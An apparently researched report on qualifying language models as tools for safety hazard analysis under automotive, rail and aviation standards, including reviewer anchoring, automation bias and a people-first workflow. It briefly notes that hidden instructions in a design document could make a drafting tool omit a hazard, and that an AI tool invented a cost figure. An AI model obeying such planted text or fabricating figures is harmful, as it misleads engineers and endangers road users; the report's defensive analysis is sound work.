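Clause 11 of ISO 26262-8 uses two ratings. Tool impact is TI1 if the company can argue that a malfunction of the tool can't introduce an error into a safety-related item or fail to detect one. Otherwise it is TI2. Tool error detection expresses how confident the company is that it would prevent or detect wrong output: TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for anything less. Together they give the tool confidence level (TCL):

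| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

According to a guide to the clause by the chipmaker Analog Devices, a tool needs qualification at tool confidence level 2 or 3 (TCL2 or TCL3) but not at TCL1. The name is confusing because a higher level means the tool needs more evidence, not that it deserves more confidence.

Siemens, which sells chip design software, points out that the level also depends on how a company uses the tool. The same compiler can be TCL1 in a project that thoroughly tests the compiled program and TCL3 in one that doesn't. So no vendor can sell a language model that is TCL1 for every purpose.

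The clause applies to any software tool, not only compilers, when a task that ISO 26262 requires relies on the tool working correctly and nobody examines or verifies the relevant output. *Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262*, a paper from before the standard's first edition, describes the standard as covering all activities in the safety lifecycle. The HARA is one of them, so clause 11 can apply to a model that drafts it. Model Engineering Solutions, a German software company, says the tool rules in ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are based on the same concepts.

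If people verify the model's output, the clause may therefore not apply to the model at all. If it does apply, confidence in their review can still lower the model's classification to TCL1.

### Formatting a table and proposing hazards

Suppose the emergency brake team has finished its HARA in a spreadsheet and asks a language model to move it into the company's template. The model could drop a row or turn a C3 into a C2, which would change an ASIL, so even this clerical task is TI2. The team writes a short program that compares every cell with the original and immediately flags any difference, which justifies TD1 and therefore TCL1. The comparison program is also a tool, because it could overlook a difference, but the team can test it by deliberately altering a few cells.

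Now the team asks the model to propose the hazardous events. This use is also TI2, because an event that never enters the list gets no ASIL and no safety goal. Suppose the analysis should contain 50 events, and the model proposes 45, of which 40 are right and 5 are wrong. Reviewers can find the 5 wrong ones by checking each entry against the design. But the 10 missing events are not in the draft, so to find them the reviewers would have to search for hazards themselves.

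The classification depends almost entirely on what the team claims about that search:

| Claim about the reviewers | Detection | Level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| They would very probably find the missing events | TD1 | TCL1 | None |
| They would find many of them | TD2 | TCL2 | Required |
| Nobody knows how many they would find | TD3 | TCL3 | Required, with stricter methods at ASIL C |

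A team that chooses TD1 because "experts review the draft" greatly reduces its paperwork without showing that those experts are likely to catch the tool's errors. Reviewers do sometimes notice omissions. One expert saw that ChatGPT's analysis of fire extinguishers left out the pressure vessel, but a single case doesn't show how often reviewers succeed.

The team could measure this by deleting some hazards from finished analyses and asking reviewers who have never seen the originals to find what is missing. If the reviewers find all 20 deleted hazards, the team can be 95% confident only that they miss fewer than about 14% of such hazards. To get that figure below 5%, they would have to find 59 out of 59. Even then, the test may overestimate how well they do, because somebody had already found every deleted hazard, and those that a model omits may be more obscure.

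Another difficulty is that the clause words both ratings in terms of tool malfunctions. Siddique argues that a plausible but incomplete hazard list doesn't count as a malfunction under current definitions. Nobody promised that the model would find every hazard, so missing some isn't a failure to do what it was supposed to do. A team could use this reasoning to argue for TI1 and skip the question of review. An assessor should reject that argument because it would defeat the purpose of the clause.

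### Could a language model pass qualification?

ISO 26262 offers four qualification methods. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, reproduces the recommendations for TCL3 from the standard's first edition:

| Method | ASIL A and B | ASIL C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | Highly recommended | Recommended |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | Highly recommended | Recommended |
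| Validation of the tool | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Development in accordance with a safety standard | Recommended | Highly recommended |

To choose the right column, the team needs the ASIL, which normally comes from the HARA that the model is helping to write. If the model misses the worst event, the team might also choose a qualification method that is too weak. The cautious solution is to assume ASIL D from the start.

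Increased confidence from use requires evidence that people have already used the tool for the same purpose under similar conditions. This works reasonably well for a compiler, whose errors tend to show up as programs that don't work correctly. But a hazard missing from an analysis may go unnoticed until an accident, so a year without complaints is little evidence that the tool's analyses are complete.

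To evaluate the development process, a carmaker would need to know how the vendor trained, tested and changed the model. It can audit a small tool supplier, but the vendor of a general-purpose model is unlikely to give one customer that much access. Development in accordance with a safety standard is even less promising, because the vendor would have to follow the standard's requirements while building the model, and a customer can't add evidence of that afterwards. According to TÜV SÜD's slides, no safety standard fully applies to software tools, so the vendor may select a relevant subset of requirements.

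That leaves validation, which is practical if the task is narrow. "Find all hazards" is impossible to test completely. A better specification is "For each of these 12 functions, propose a malfunction for each of the seven guide words, or explain why none applies." A program can check that the model has filled in all 84 entries, and experts can judge a sample of them. The qualification would cover only this task, and the team would still need another way to find hazards that the guide words don't suggest.

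Software development offers more automatic checks. *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes AI tools that design software, write code and tests, and review the results under ISO 26262. Slotosch classifies each tool and checks its output with conventional methods such as static analysis and measurements of how much of the code the tests have run, leaving only a few steps to people. Slotosch describes the concept as mainly theoretical. It would also be hard to apply to a HARA, because no program can measure what share of the hazards an analysis has covered.

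### Railways, aircraft and autonomous products

Railway software has its own standard, EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023. It divides tools into three classes by their effect on the executable code:

- T1 tools produce nothing that can contribute to the code. A text editor is an example.
- T2 tools help to test or verify the software. They can miss a defect but can't create one.
- T3 tools produce output that contributes to the code, directly or indirectly. A compiler is an example.

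Suppliers must justify their choice of T2 and T3 tools and consider how each could fail. For T3 tools, they also need evidence that the output is correct or that they would detect errors in it. IEC 61508 has the same three classes.

EN 50716 covers software development, while a railway hazard analysis belongs to EN 50126 and often begins before any software exists. The tool classes therefore don't formally apply to it. If a supplier adopted them voluntarily, the class would depend on how the supplier read the word "indirectly" in their definitions. Hazards lead to requirements and requirements lead to code, so the tool could be said to contribute to the code indirectly, which suggests T3. But the standard puts a requirements tool that generates no code in T1. The rules about people apply more clearly, because a competent team must identify the hazards whatever software it uses. The assessment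 body can also ask how the project used a language model, since it examines how the project manages safety.

In aviation, DO-330 describes how to qualify a tool at one of five tool qualification levels, from TQL-5, the least demanding, to TQL-1. DO-178C, the software standard, determines which level applies. It requires qualification only if the tool replaces, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output as that standard prescribes.

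| What the tool could do | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its output also justifies omitting other steps | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A functional hazard assessment (FHA) doesn't fit this table because it is done under ARP4761A, before the software steps in DO-178C, and its results determine the software levels in the top row. A model that drafts an FHA also doesn't write or verify the aircraft's software, although a severity class that is too low could weaken all the later work. Other fields can use DO-330 too, but another document has to define when it applies and at which level. A manufacturer could agree on this with the certifying authority for a particular project.

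UL 4600 covers tools in the same clause as off-the-shelf and legacy components. It has no scale like the TCL, so the developer identifies the tools that could affect safety and argues in the safety case that it has addressed the risk from them. This can include tools used for hazard analysis, because the safety case relies on the hazard log. In the robotaxi example, the company could record an open doubt about the log because a language model drafted part of it and nobody has independently searched for omissions. The company's own reviewers and the independent assessor could then both question that part of the log.

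### Changing answers, changing models

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different hazard lists. Charrier (2026), in *AI-Based Tooling*, a presentation from the software company Wind River, considers this a poor fit for qualification, where tools are expected to be predictable. Charrier also asks whether anyone can estimate how many false alarms and omissions a model will produce, and whether the model can explain its decisions.

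Random variation can mislead researchers too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* tested whether stricter written principles made a model's analysis cover more of the hazards of AI safety tools. Coverage became complete in an early trial, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with fixed settings.

Fixed settings make a result easier to reproduce, but not more complete. A model that misses a hazard under fixed settings will tend to miss it every time. Variation can even be useful. If a model proposes a certain hazard in 30% of runs, one run misses it 70% of the time, but the chance that ten runs all miss it is only about 3%:

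0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

Repeated runs will not find a hazard that the model always misses, and they produce more wrong entries for reviewers to check.

Updates are a separate problem because a confidence-from-use argument holds only for one version of a tool, and the vendor of a hosted model can change it overnight, perhaps without telling customers exactly what changed. ISO 26262 also calls for the company to record the tool's version and configuration, which for a model includes the prompt, the solved examples and any documents it can search. In the *SAFARI* benchmark, asking models to write out their reasoning made false QM grades much more common, so a company should repeat its validation whenever the prompt or the model changes.

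*Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool that deals with part of this. For every run, it records the model, the random seed, the settings and its own version. It also creates an empty entry for each combination of a controller, a command and one of the four ways a command can be unsafe, and the model has to fill in the entry or explain why it doesn't apply. The tool then runs eight automatic checks for problems such as vague constraints, unverified references to standards and missing links. If errors remain, it won't produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer gives a written reason.

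This makes it hard for the model to skip an entry. But if the model leaves a controller out of the control structure, the tool creates no entries for that controller, and the finished table still looks complete. Using a fixed version and keeping a log cannot make up for having no specification of the correct hazard list.

### Confidential designs

A useful prompt may contain unpublished design data, including weaknesses that the engineers haven't fixed yet. A supplier's contract with a carmaker may forbid sending such data to an outside provider. Running the model on the company's own computers keeps the data in-house, but it requires suitable hardware and staff, and the company may have to accept a weaker model.

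Keeping a complete record of prompts can make confidentiality harder to maintain, because the prompts contain secrets. By default, the tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* logs only a hash of each prompt and answer. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if the text does. An assessor can use it to confirm that a document is the original, but nobody can reconstruct the document from it. If the company keeps only hashes, the assessor can't read what the engineers asked. It would be better to store the full text in a protected archive and use the hashes to detect changes.

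| Problem | Fixed model version | Stored prompts and outputs | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output varies between runs | Helps if the settings are fixed too | Preserves the answer the team used | Gives more control over the settings |
| Vendor changes the tool | Solves it until the vendor withdraws the version | Shows which version produced which entry | Solves it as long as the company keeps the files |
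| No specification of correct output | Doesn't help | Helps reviewers trace an entry, but not find omissions | Doesn't help |
| Confidential data leaves the company | Doesn't help | Creates another archive to protect | Solves it if the whole system runs locally |

Stored outputs are particularly important because a vehicle can remain in use after the AI model is no longer available. If an accident ten years later raises doubts about a hazard, engineers may be unable to run the old version, but they will still need to know which entries came from the model, who reviewed them and what the reviewer changed.

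### ISO/IEC TS 22440

A new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, may answer some of these questions. According to DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, it has requirements for three situations: AI within a safety function, conventional technology that keeps an AI system safe, and AI that helps to "design, develop and verify" safety functions. BSI says the document also considers how security threats can affect safety. For example, an attacker could hide instructions in a design document that make a drafting tool leave out a hazard.

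A forerunner of the specification, ISO/IEC TR 5469 of January 2024, already covered AI used to design and develop safety functions. As a technical report, it gives information but sets no requirements. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* presents the report as a reference for developers, assessors and regulators.

Annex C of the 2026 committee draft covers the classification and qualification of AI-based software tools, according to ELISA Project's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a group that works on Linux in safety-critical systems. Siddique criticises the annex for treating each output as correct or incorrect and then assessing whether people can catch the errors. On this account, the annex has the same weakness as clause 11 of ISO 26262-8, because both rely on reviewers without addressing how the AI's draft affects what they look for. Siddique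 would rather qualify the whole workflow than the tool alone.

It is also unclear whether the specification covers hazard analysis. Analysts use a hazard analysis to decide which safety functions a system needs. A narrow reading would place this work before anyone designs, develops or verifies those functions, while a broader reading would count it as part of development. The committee could settle this by listing hazard analysis among the uses in Annex C.

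The text may still change. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The next edition of ISO 26262-8 will also cover software tools, but the scope statement of its March 2026 working draft, in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, doesn't mention AI.

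### Positions of regulators and practitioners

In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European aviation regulator EASA (2026) wrote that tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". If an organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA applies this to AI-based tools used by organisations that aviation authorities have approved, and doesn't limit it to software development. The paper is a contribution to an international discussion and isn't binding.

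EASA is still developing its guidance. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists AI-based tools as a work item for 2024 to 2027. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August on the third issue of its concept paper on AI, which adds techniques such as reinforcement learning and symbolic AI.

The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) set an interim policy for the agency's employees and contractors, with a cancellation date of 23 March 2026. The aviation news outlet AIN (2025) reported that staff could not cite generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision. An FAA engineer could not, for example, have accepted a severity class on the grounds that a chatbot agreed with it. The policy did not regulate what manufacturers may use to draft an FHA. In its 2024 roadmap for AI in aircraft, the FAA also advises people to treat AI as a tool and to assign responsibility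 clearly. For a hazard analysis, that would mean a named engineer answers for every entry, including those a model wrote.

Practitioners at a workshop in London in June 2026 reached a similar working position. The ELISA Project, which organised the workshop with the software company Canonical, reports that they would use AI but keep a person in the loop, and would claim no credit for its output until qualification standards address AI. In a hazard analysis, claiming no credit would mean that the team still does every search and review it would have done without the model.

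One speaker at the workshop warned that an AI writing a safety manual can quickly produce 20 or 30 plausible pages without covering the right assumptions. Another, who had used an AI search tool while preparing slides, told the audience to disregard a cost figure that turned out to be invented. A missing assumption or hazard is harder to notice than an invented figure, which a reader can check against its source.

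EASA's paper warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A tool can skip qualification only if its output is verified fully and independently, which is stricter than an ordinary review. To verify a hazard list that way, people who haven't seen the model's draft would have to search for hazards themselves and then compare the two lists. This would use up much of the time the model saved, but it would give the company evidence about omissions that it couldn't get from reading the draft.

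## How can people and AI divide the work without weakening the analysis?

Searching for hazards without looking at the AI's draft takes time, so it is worth doing only if seeing the draft makes people worse at searching. Two well-studied effects suggest it does. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for other evidence. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

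*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a conference paper on nuclear safety reviews, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an engineer accepts an AI's C1 rating for an event that should be rated C3. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine didn't flag it, such as a hazard missing from the draft.

### What the experiments found

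The clearest figures come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
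|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This result is worrying for a HARA because choosing a grade on a scale resembles choosing a severity or controllability class. But the gap between the columns combines the benefit of good suggestions with the harm from bad ones, and doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done alone.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. The study had only nine readers, too few to show that experts are immune to automation bias, and the mammography experiment suggests they aren't.

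Bad AI advice can also reduce accuracy more than good advice improves it. Stein cites a randomised study in which accurate AI raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI also explained its answers, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline.

Most of these experiments test errors of commission, but omission is the greater danger in a hazard analysis. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag. A review meeting is therefore a weak safeguard if everyone in it has read the same draft. Personal accountability helped more and reduced both kinds of error, but just following a procedure didn't give the same protection.

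None of these experiments tested safety engineers. Stein says direct evidence on nuclear safety reviewers is limited because they have only begun to use AI. Qi and colleagues came closest within hazard analysis, comparing a single request to ChatGPT, repeated requests and a two-way exchange with experts. But they judged the results against published analyses and didn't measure whether ChatGPT's answers narrowed the experts' own search. Engineers also have days or weeks for a HARA, which may give them more time to question a draft or to get used to trusting it.

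### Does it matter who goes first?

The best trial gives only partial support for having people think before they see an AI's draft, so that the draft doesn't narrow their thinking. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 70 physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%. Those who wrote their own answers first averaged 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards.

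The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten points. However, the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points.

This result might not carry over to hazard analysis. The AI alone scored about 90%, so physicians who moved towards its answers usually improved. If an AI knows less than the engineers, moving towards its answers makes their analysis worse. The trial also scored answers to set cases, so it provides little evidence about hazards that neither the person nor the AI would have thought of.

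The AI also anchored on the physician's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it had not. *From Tool to Teammate*, the trial's 2025 preprint, reports that the AI had instructions to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's input.

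In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in simulations with 21 configurations of eight models. When the clinician's notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro with its high reasoning setting was practically unaffected. Telling the models that the clinician was uncertain restored much of the lost accuracy in the three models tested this way.

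Telling an AI to think independently is therefore not enough. Engineers who want a separate opinion from an AI should ask for it before giving the AI their list.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, recording a provisional decision before seeing the AI's findings did not lengthen the task. Hazard analysis may differ, because reading an X-ray takes minutes, while a full search for hazards takes much longer than a quick check of somebody else's list.

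### The competence shadow

Siddique turned these concerns into a mathematical model in March 2026. A reviewer who starts from an AI's draft works in its "competence shadow", meaning the draft keeps the reviewer from considering some hazards at all. The model measures quality as the share of real hazards that the finished analysis includes.

Suppose an analyst working alone finds 85% of the hazards (H = 0.85) and the AI finds 65% (A = 0.65). If the AI drafts and the analyst reviews, Siddique assumes four losses:

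- The draft frames the problem, so the reviewer can think of only 80% of the hazards they could otherwise have found.
- Checking the draft takes 70% of the effort, which leaves 30% for a new search.
- The reviewer doubts findings that the AI didn't make and keeps only 70% of them.
- Managers see how fast the AI works and cut the available time to 60%.

Multiplying these gives the share of the analyst's ability that remains:

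0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.10

The analyst would normally find 85% of the hazards the AI missed, but now finds only about 8.6% of them. The AI missed 35% of the total, so the final result is:

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 0.68

The analyst who alone would have found 85% ends up with 68%, even though the AI contributed hazards of its own.

Siddique compares this arrangement with three others. In the formulas, k is the number of people, and s is the 0.10 calculated above.

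| Arrangement | Share of hazards found | Other assumed values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, people review | A + (1 − A) × [1 − (1 − s × H)^k] | k = 1 | 68% |
| People and AI work separately, then merge their lists | 1 − r × b − (1 − r) × (1 − H)^k × (1 − A) | k = 3; r = 0.3 of hazards are prone to shared blind spots; everyone misses b = 0.4 of those | 88% |
| AI does clerical work only | H × (1 − e × d) | Chance e = 0.03 that clerical work affects the analysis; it then affects d = 0.5 of the hazards | 84% |
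| People first, AI second | H + (1 − H) × p × (1 − n) × A | People accept p = 0.7 of valid suggestions; their list narrows the AI's search by n = 0.3 | 90% |

### Testing the model

Siddique's value of 30% for attention is a particularly doubtful assumption, because it implies that a reviewer with 30% of the time finds 30% as many hazards. People usually find the obvious ones early. If each hour instead uncovers the same fraction of the hazards not yet found, the reviewer finds more in a short search, but the result rises only from 68% to 71%, so the loss is not just a product of that assumption.

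The paper also gives a threshold for the AI's ability, above which drafting and reviewing is no worse than the analyst alone. It puts this at 0.74, but its own formula gives a stricter value:

0.85 × (1 − 0.1008) / (1 − 0.1008 × 0.85) = 0.84

With an AI at 0.74, the finished analysis would contain 76% of the hazards, well short of 85%. Under Siddique's assumptions, this arrangement weakens the analysis unless the AI is almost as good as the analyst.

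The figure for merged lists has a different problem, because it compares three analysts and an AI with one analyst. For one analyst and the AI, the formula gives 84.3%, less than the 85% the same analyst finds alone. That is impossible, because adding the AI's list can't remove a hazard from the analyst's list.

The error is that Siddique lowers the merged result to account for shared blind spots but doesn't do the same for the 85% baseline. If the AI is left out of the formula, a single analyst finds 77.5%, so merging with the AI adds nearly seven points. Three analysts find 87.8% without the AI and 87.9% with it. Almost all of the advantage in Siddique's example therefore comes from the two extra people.

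The people-first result of 90% assumes that the analyst has the full time, while the reviewer in the draft-and-review case has only 60% of that time. If the analyst's time is cut by the same amount, the people-first result falls to 67%, slightly below draft-and-review. Under the more realistic assumption about search time, people-first gets 78% and draft-and-review gets 71%. Having analysts work first therefore helps, but a company that uses the AI as a reason to shorten their search can lose more than the AI adds.

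The model also leaves out false alarms. It counts only the real hazards found, so an AI that listed every conceivable danger would score 100%. In practice, somebody has to reject the wrong entries, which leaves less time for the search. The model therefore understates the time that merging and people-first take.

After these corrections, the percentages and the ranking of merged lists against people-first are not reliable. What remains is a simple condition that a company can test. Drafting and reviewing matches the analyst alone only if the reviewers find at least this share of the hazards the AI missed:

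(H − A) / (1 − A) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 57%

A company could use the deleted-hazards test described earlier to estimate what share of missing hazards its reviewers actually find. If they find 20%, the company should change the arrangement, even if the draft looks good.

### Applying STPA to the AI tool

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* presents meta-STPA, a method that treats an AI-assisted hazard analysis tool as a hazardous system and applies STPA to it. The controllers in that system are the language model, the automatic checks, the procedure that compares several models, the gate that controls export, and the engineer.

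The next step in the analysis is to identify how each controller's actions could be unsafe. The tool might call the model without logging the call, or email a report while errors remain. Someone could also tamper with the system description to steer the model away from a hazard. Each problem leads to a constraint, and the constraints become eight rules for the software around the model. Another 21 principles govern what the model writes. For example, it must cover every control action, must not invent standards, and must ask the engineer what it has missed.

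The strongest evidence concerns these 21 principles. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as invented citations or overconfident verdicts, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. Adding the 21 principles to the prompt raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85. A general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest had practically no effect. Adding the eight software rules didn't improve the scores further, which is unsurprising because a log or an export gate can't change an individual answer.

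The researchers also had models apply STPA to the tool itself, to see whether they would arrive at the same eight rules. Two strong models together produced all eight, and a weaker pair produced three. But the prompt already contained the rules, so this is poor evidence that the models derived them. With an empty prompt, the weaker pair averaged 4.7 rules over three runs, compared with 3.0 with the full prompt. The paper doesn't report how the strong pair performed with an empty prompt.

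No practising safety engineer scored the outputs, and the researchers themselves decided what counted as safe. The tests also don't measure how many real hazards the tool finds. Under the same rules, the average number of unsafe control actions listed per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4, and nobody checked how many of these were valid.

A more basic gap is that none of the eight rules requires engineers to search for hazards before they see the model's proposals. The model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure, and the engineer then reviews them, which is the arrangement Siddique considers most harmful. The safeguards usefully make the AI's work traceable, but engineers are asked to challenge it only after its proposals have anchored their thinking.

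### A HARA with people first and AI second

LASAR, a HARA tool from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, uses a language model to produce preliminary assessments that engineers review, change or approve. Fraunhofer IKS instead proposes a process led by engineers, because the answer to a single prompt such as "list hazards" is hard to trace and review. Fraunhofer IIS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* notes that a sufficiently complete list often takes expert workshops and several rounds of review, which creates pressure to automate.

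For the emergency brake from the earlier examples, a team could search for hazards itself first and use the AI afterwards. The table shows one way to do this. The requirements come from ISO 26262 unless marked otherwise.

| Step | Who acts | What the team records | Requirement the record serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the item | Engineers | Item definition with a version number | Item definition (Part 3, clause 5) |
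| 2. Search without AI | Two engineers separately, then the whole team | Dated list of hazardous events, locked before anyone runs the AI | Hazard identification (Part 3, clause 6) |
| 3. Search without the engineers' list | AI, using only the item definition | Model version, settings, prompt and full output | Tool version and configuration (Part 8, clause 11), if the tool rules apply |
| 4. Look for gaps | AI, now with the engineers' list | The same details as in step 3 | The same requirement as in step 3 |
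| 5. Judge the proposals | A named engineer, with specialists where needed | Decision and reason for each proposal; origin of each event | Supports the check for completeness; ISO 26262 does not require the origin |
| 6. Rate severity, exposure and controllability | Engineers propose; a named engineer decides each class | Class, reason and any unresolved doubt | Rationale for each class (Part 3, clause 6) |
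| 7. Derive ASILs and safety goals | A program adds up the classes; engineers write the goals; AI looks for missing links | ASIL and safety goal for each event | ASILs and safety goals (Part 3, clause 6) |
| 8. Verify the HARA | An engineer who did not choose the classes | Verification report with corrections | Verification (Part 3, clause 6) |
| 9. Review it independently | A reviewer at grade I3 | Confirmation review report | Confirmation measures (Part 2) |

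Suppose the engineers lock a list of 40 hazardous events. In step 3, the AI proposes 70 events. The named engineer finds that 26 match events on the list, 8 are valid and new, and 36 are wrong, duplicated or merely causes, such as "the radar connector corrodes". In step 4, the AI finds two more valid events, which brings the total to 50.

Because the AI didn't see the engineers' list in step 3, the team can apply the capture-recapture formula to the two searches. The engineers found 40 events and the AI found 34 valid ones, with 26 in common:

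40 × 34 / 26 = 52

This suggests that at least two events are still missing, so the team has reason to keep looking. The team can't use the result of step 4 in this formula, because the AI had already seen the list by then.

One of the new events is unintended hard braking on a downhill bend while the car tows a trailer. The engineers choose S3 for severity and C3 for controllability, since the trailer could push the car into oncoming traffic before the driver can react. They choose E1 for exposure because most drivers hardly ever tow. The ratings add up to 7, which corresponds to ASIL A.

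The team asks the AI only now for reasons why any of the classes might be too low. It replies that the manufacturer sells this model as a towing car and that some owners tow every weekend. The team can't rule this out, so the named engineer follows the standard's advice for cases of doubt and changes E1 to E2. This raises the sum to 8, so the event gets ASIL B. The record justifies the change with the sales data the team then looked up, not with the AI's suggestion.

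The team doesn't ask the AI whether a class is too high, because models in the *SAFARI* benchmark wrongly graded many events QM, and a persuasive argument for a lower class could mislead a tired engineer. Asking only whether a class is too low can lead to overrating, so the named engineer still has to reject weak objections.

The independent reviewer can add a check that the standard doesn't require. The reviewer searches for hazards in one of the item's functions before opening the HARA, then compares the results with the team's list. This tests the work of both the people and the AI, and keeps the reviewer from anchoring on the team's hazards during the search.

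Siddique suggests that assessors ask which arrangement each activity used, whether the AI was good enough for it, and where the entries came from. Assessors can answer most of these questions from the locked list and the recorded origins. Without them, an assessor might not be able to tell whether a HARA table came from a thorough human search or from a draft that somebody approved quickly.

The arrangement saves little time on the search for hazards. It does save time on formatting, checking links and preparing documents, but its main benefit is finding additional hazards. The project plan should therefore fix the hours for step 2 before anyone uses the AI, and a manager who wants to cut those hours should have to justify the cut in writing.

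### What would differ in rail and aviation

In rail, the railway and the supplier would each need a locked list for their own search. If the supplier's AI proposed a valid system-level hazard, the supplier would have to report it to the railway, not just add it to its own analysis. For significant changes, Regulation 402/2013 already requires the hazard log to show where each hazard came from, so recording the AI as the origin would fit that requirement.

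The railway would also replace step 6 with its choice of an acceptance principle. If it chose explicit risk estimation, it would need figures such as how often a dispatcher stops a moving train. An AI could suggest where to look for these figures, but they should come from observations or from an expert who can defend them. The assessment body could trace a few hazards from the two locked lists to the tests.

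In aviation, the separate searches should begin one step earlier, with the list of the aircraft's functions, because an FHA covers only the functions on that list. The team would then choose one severity class for each failure condition instead of three classes for each event. An AI could help by suggesting which alerts a single failure might set off together, the combination that Boeing didn't simulate for MCAS. People would still have to judge whether pilots could cope with those alerts, and the manufacturer would have to defend the resulting class to the certifying authority.
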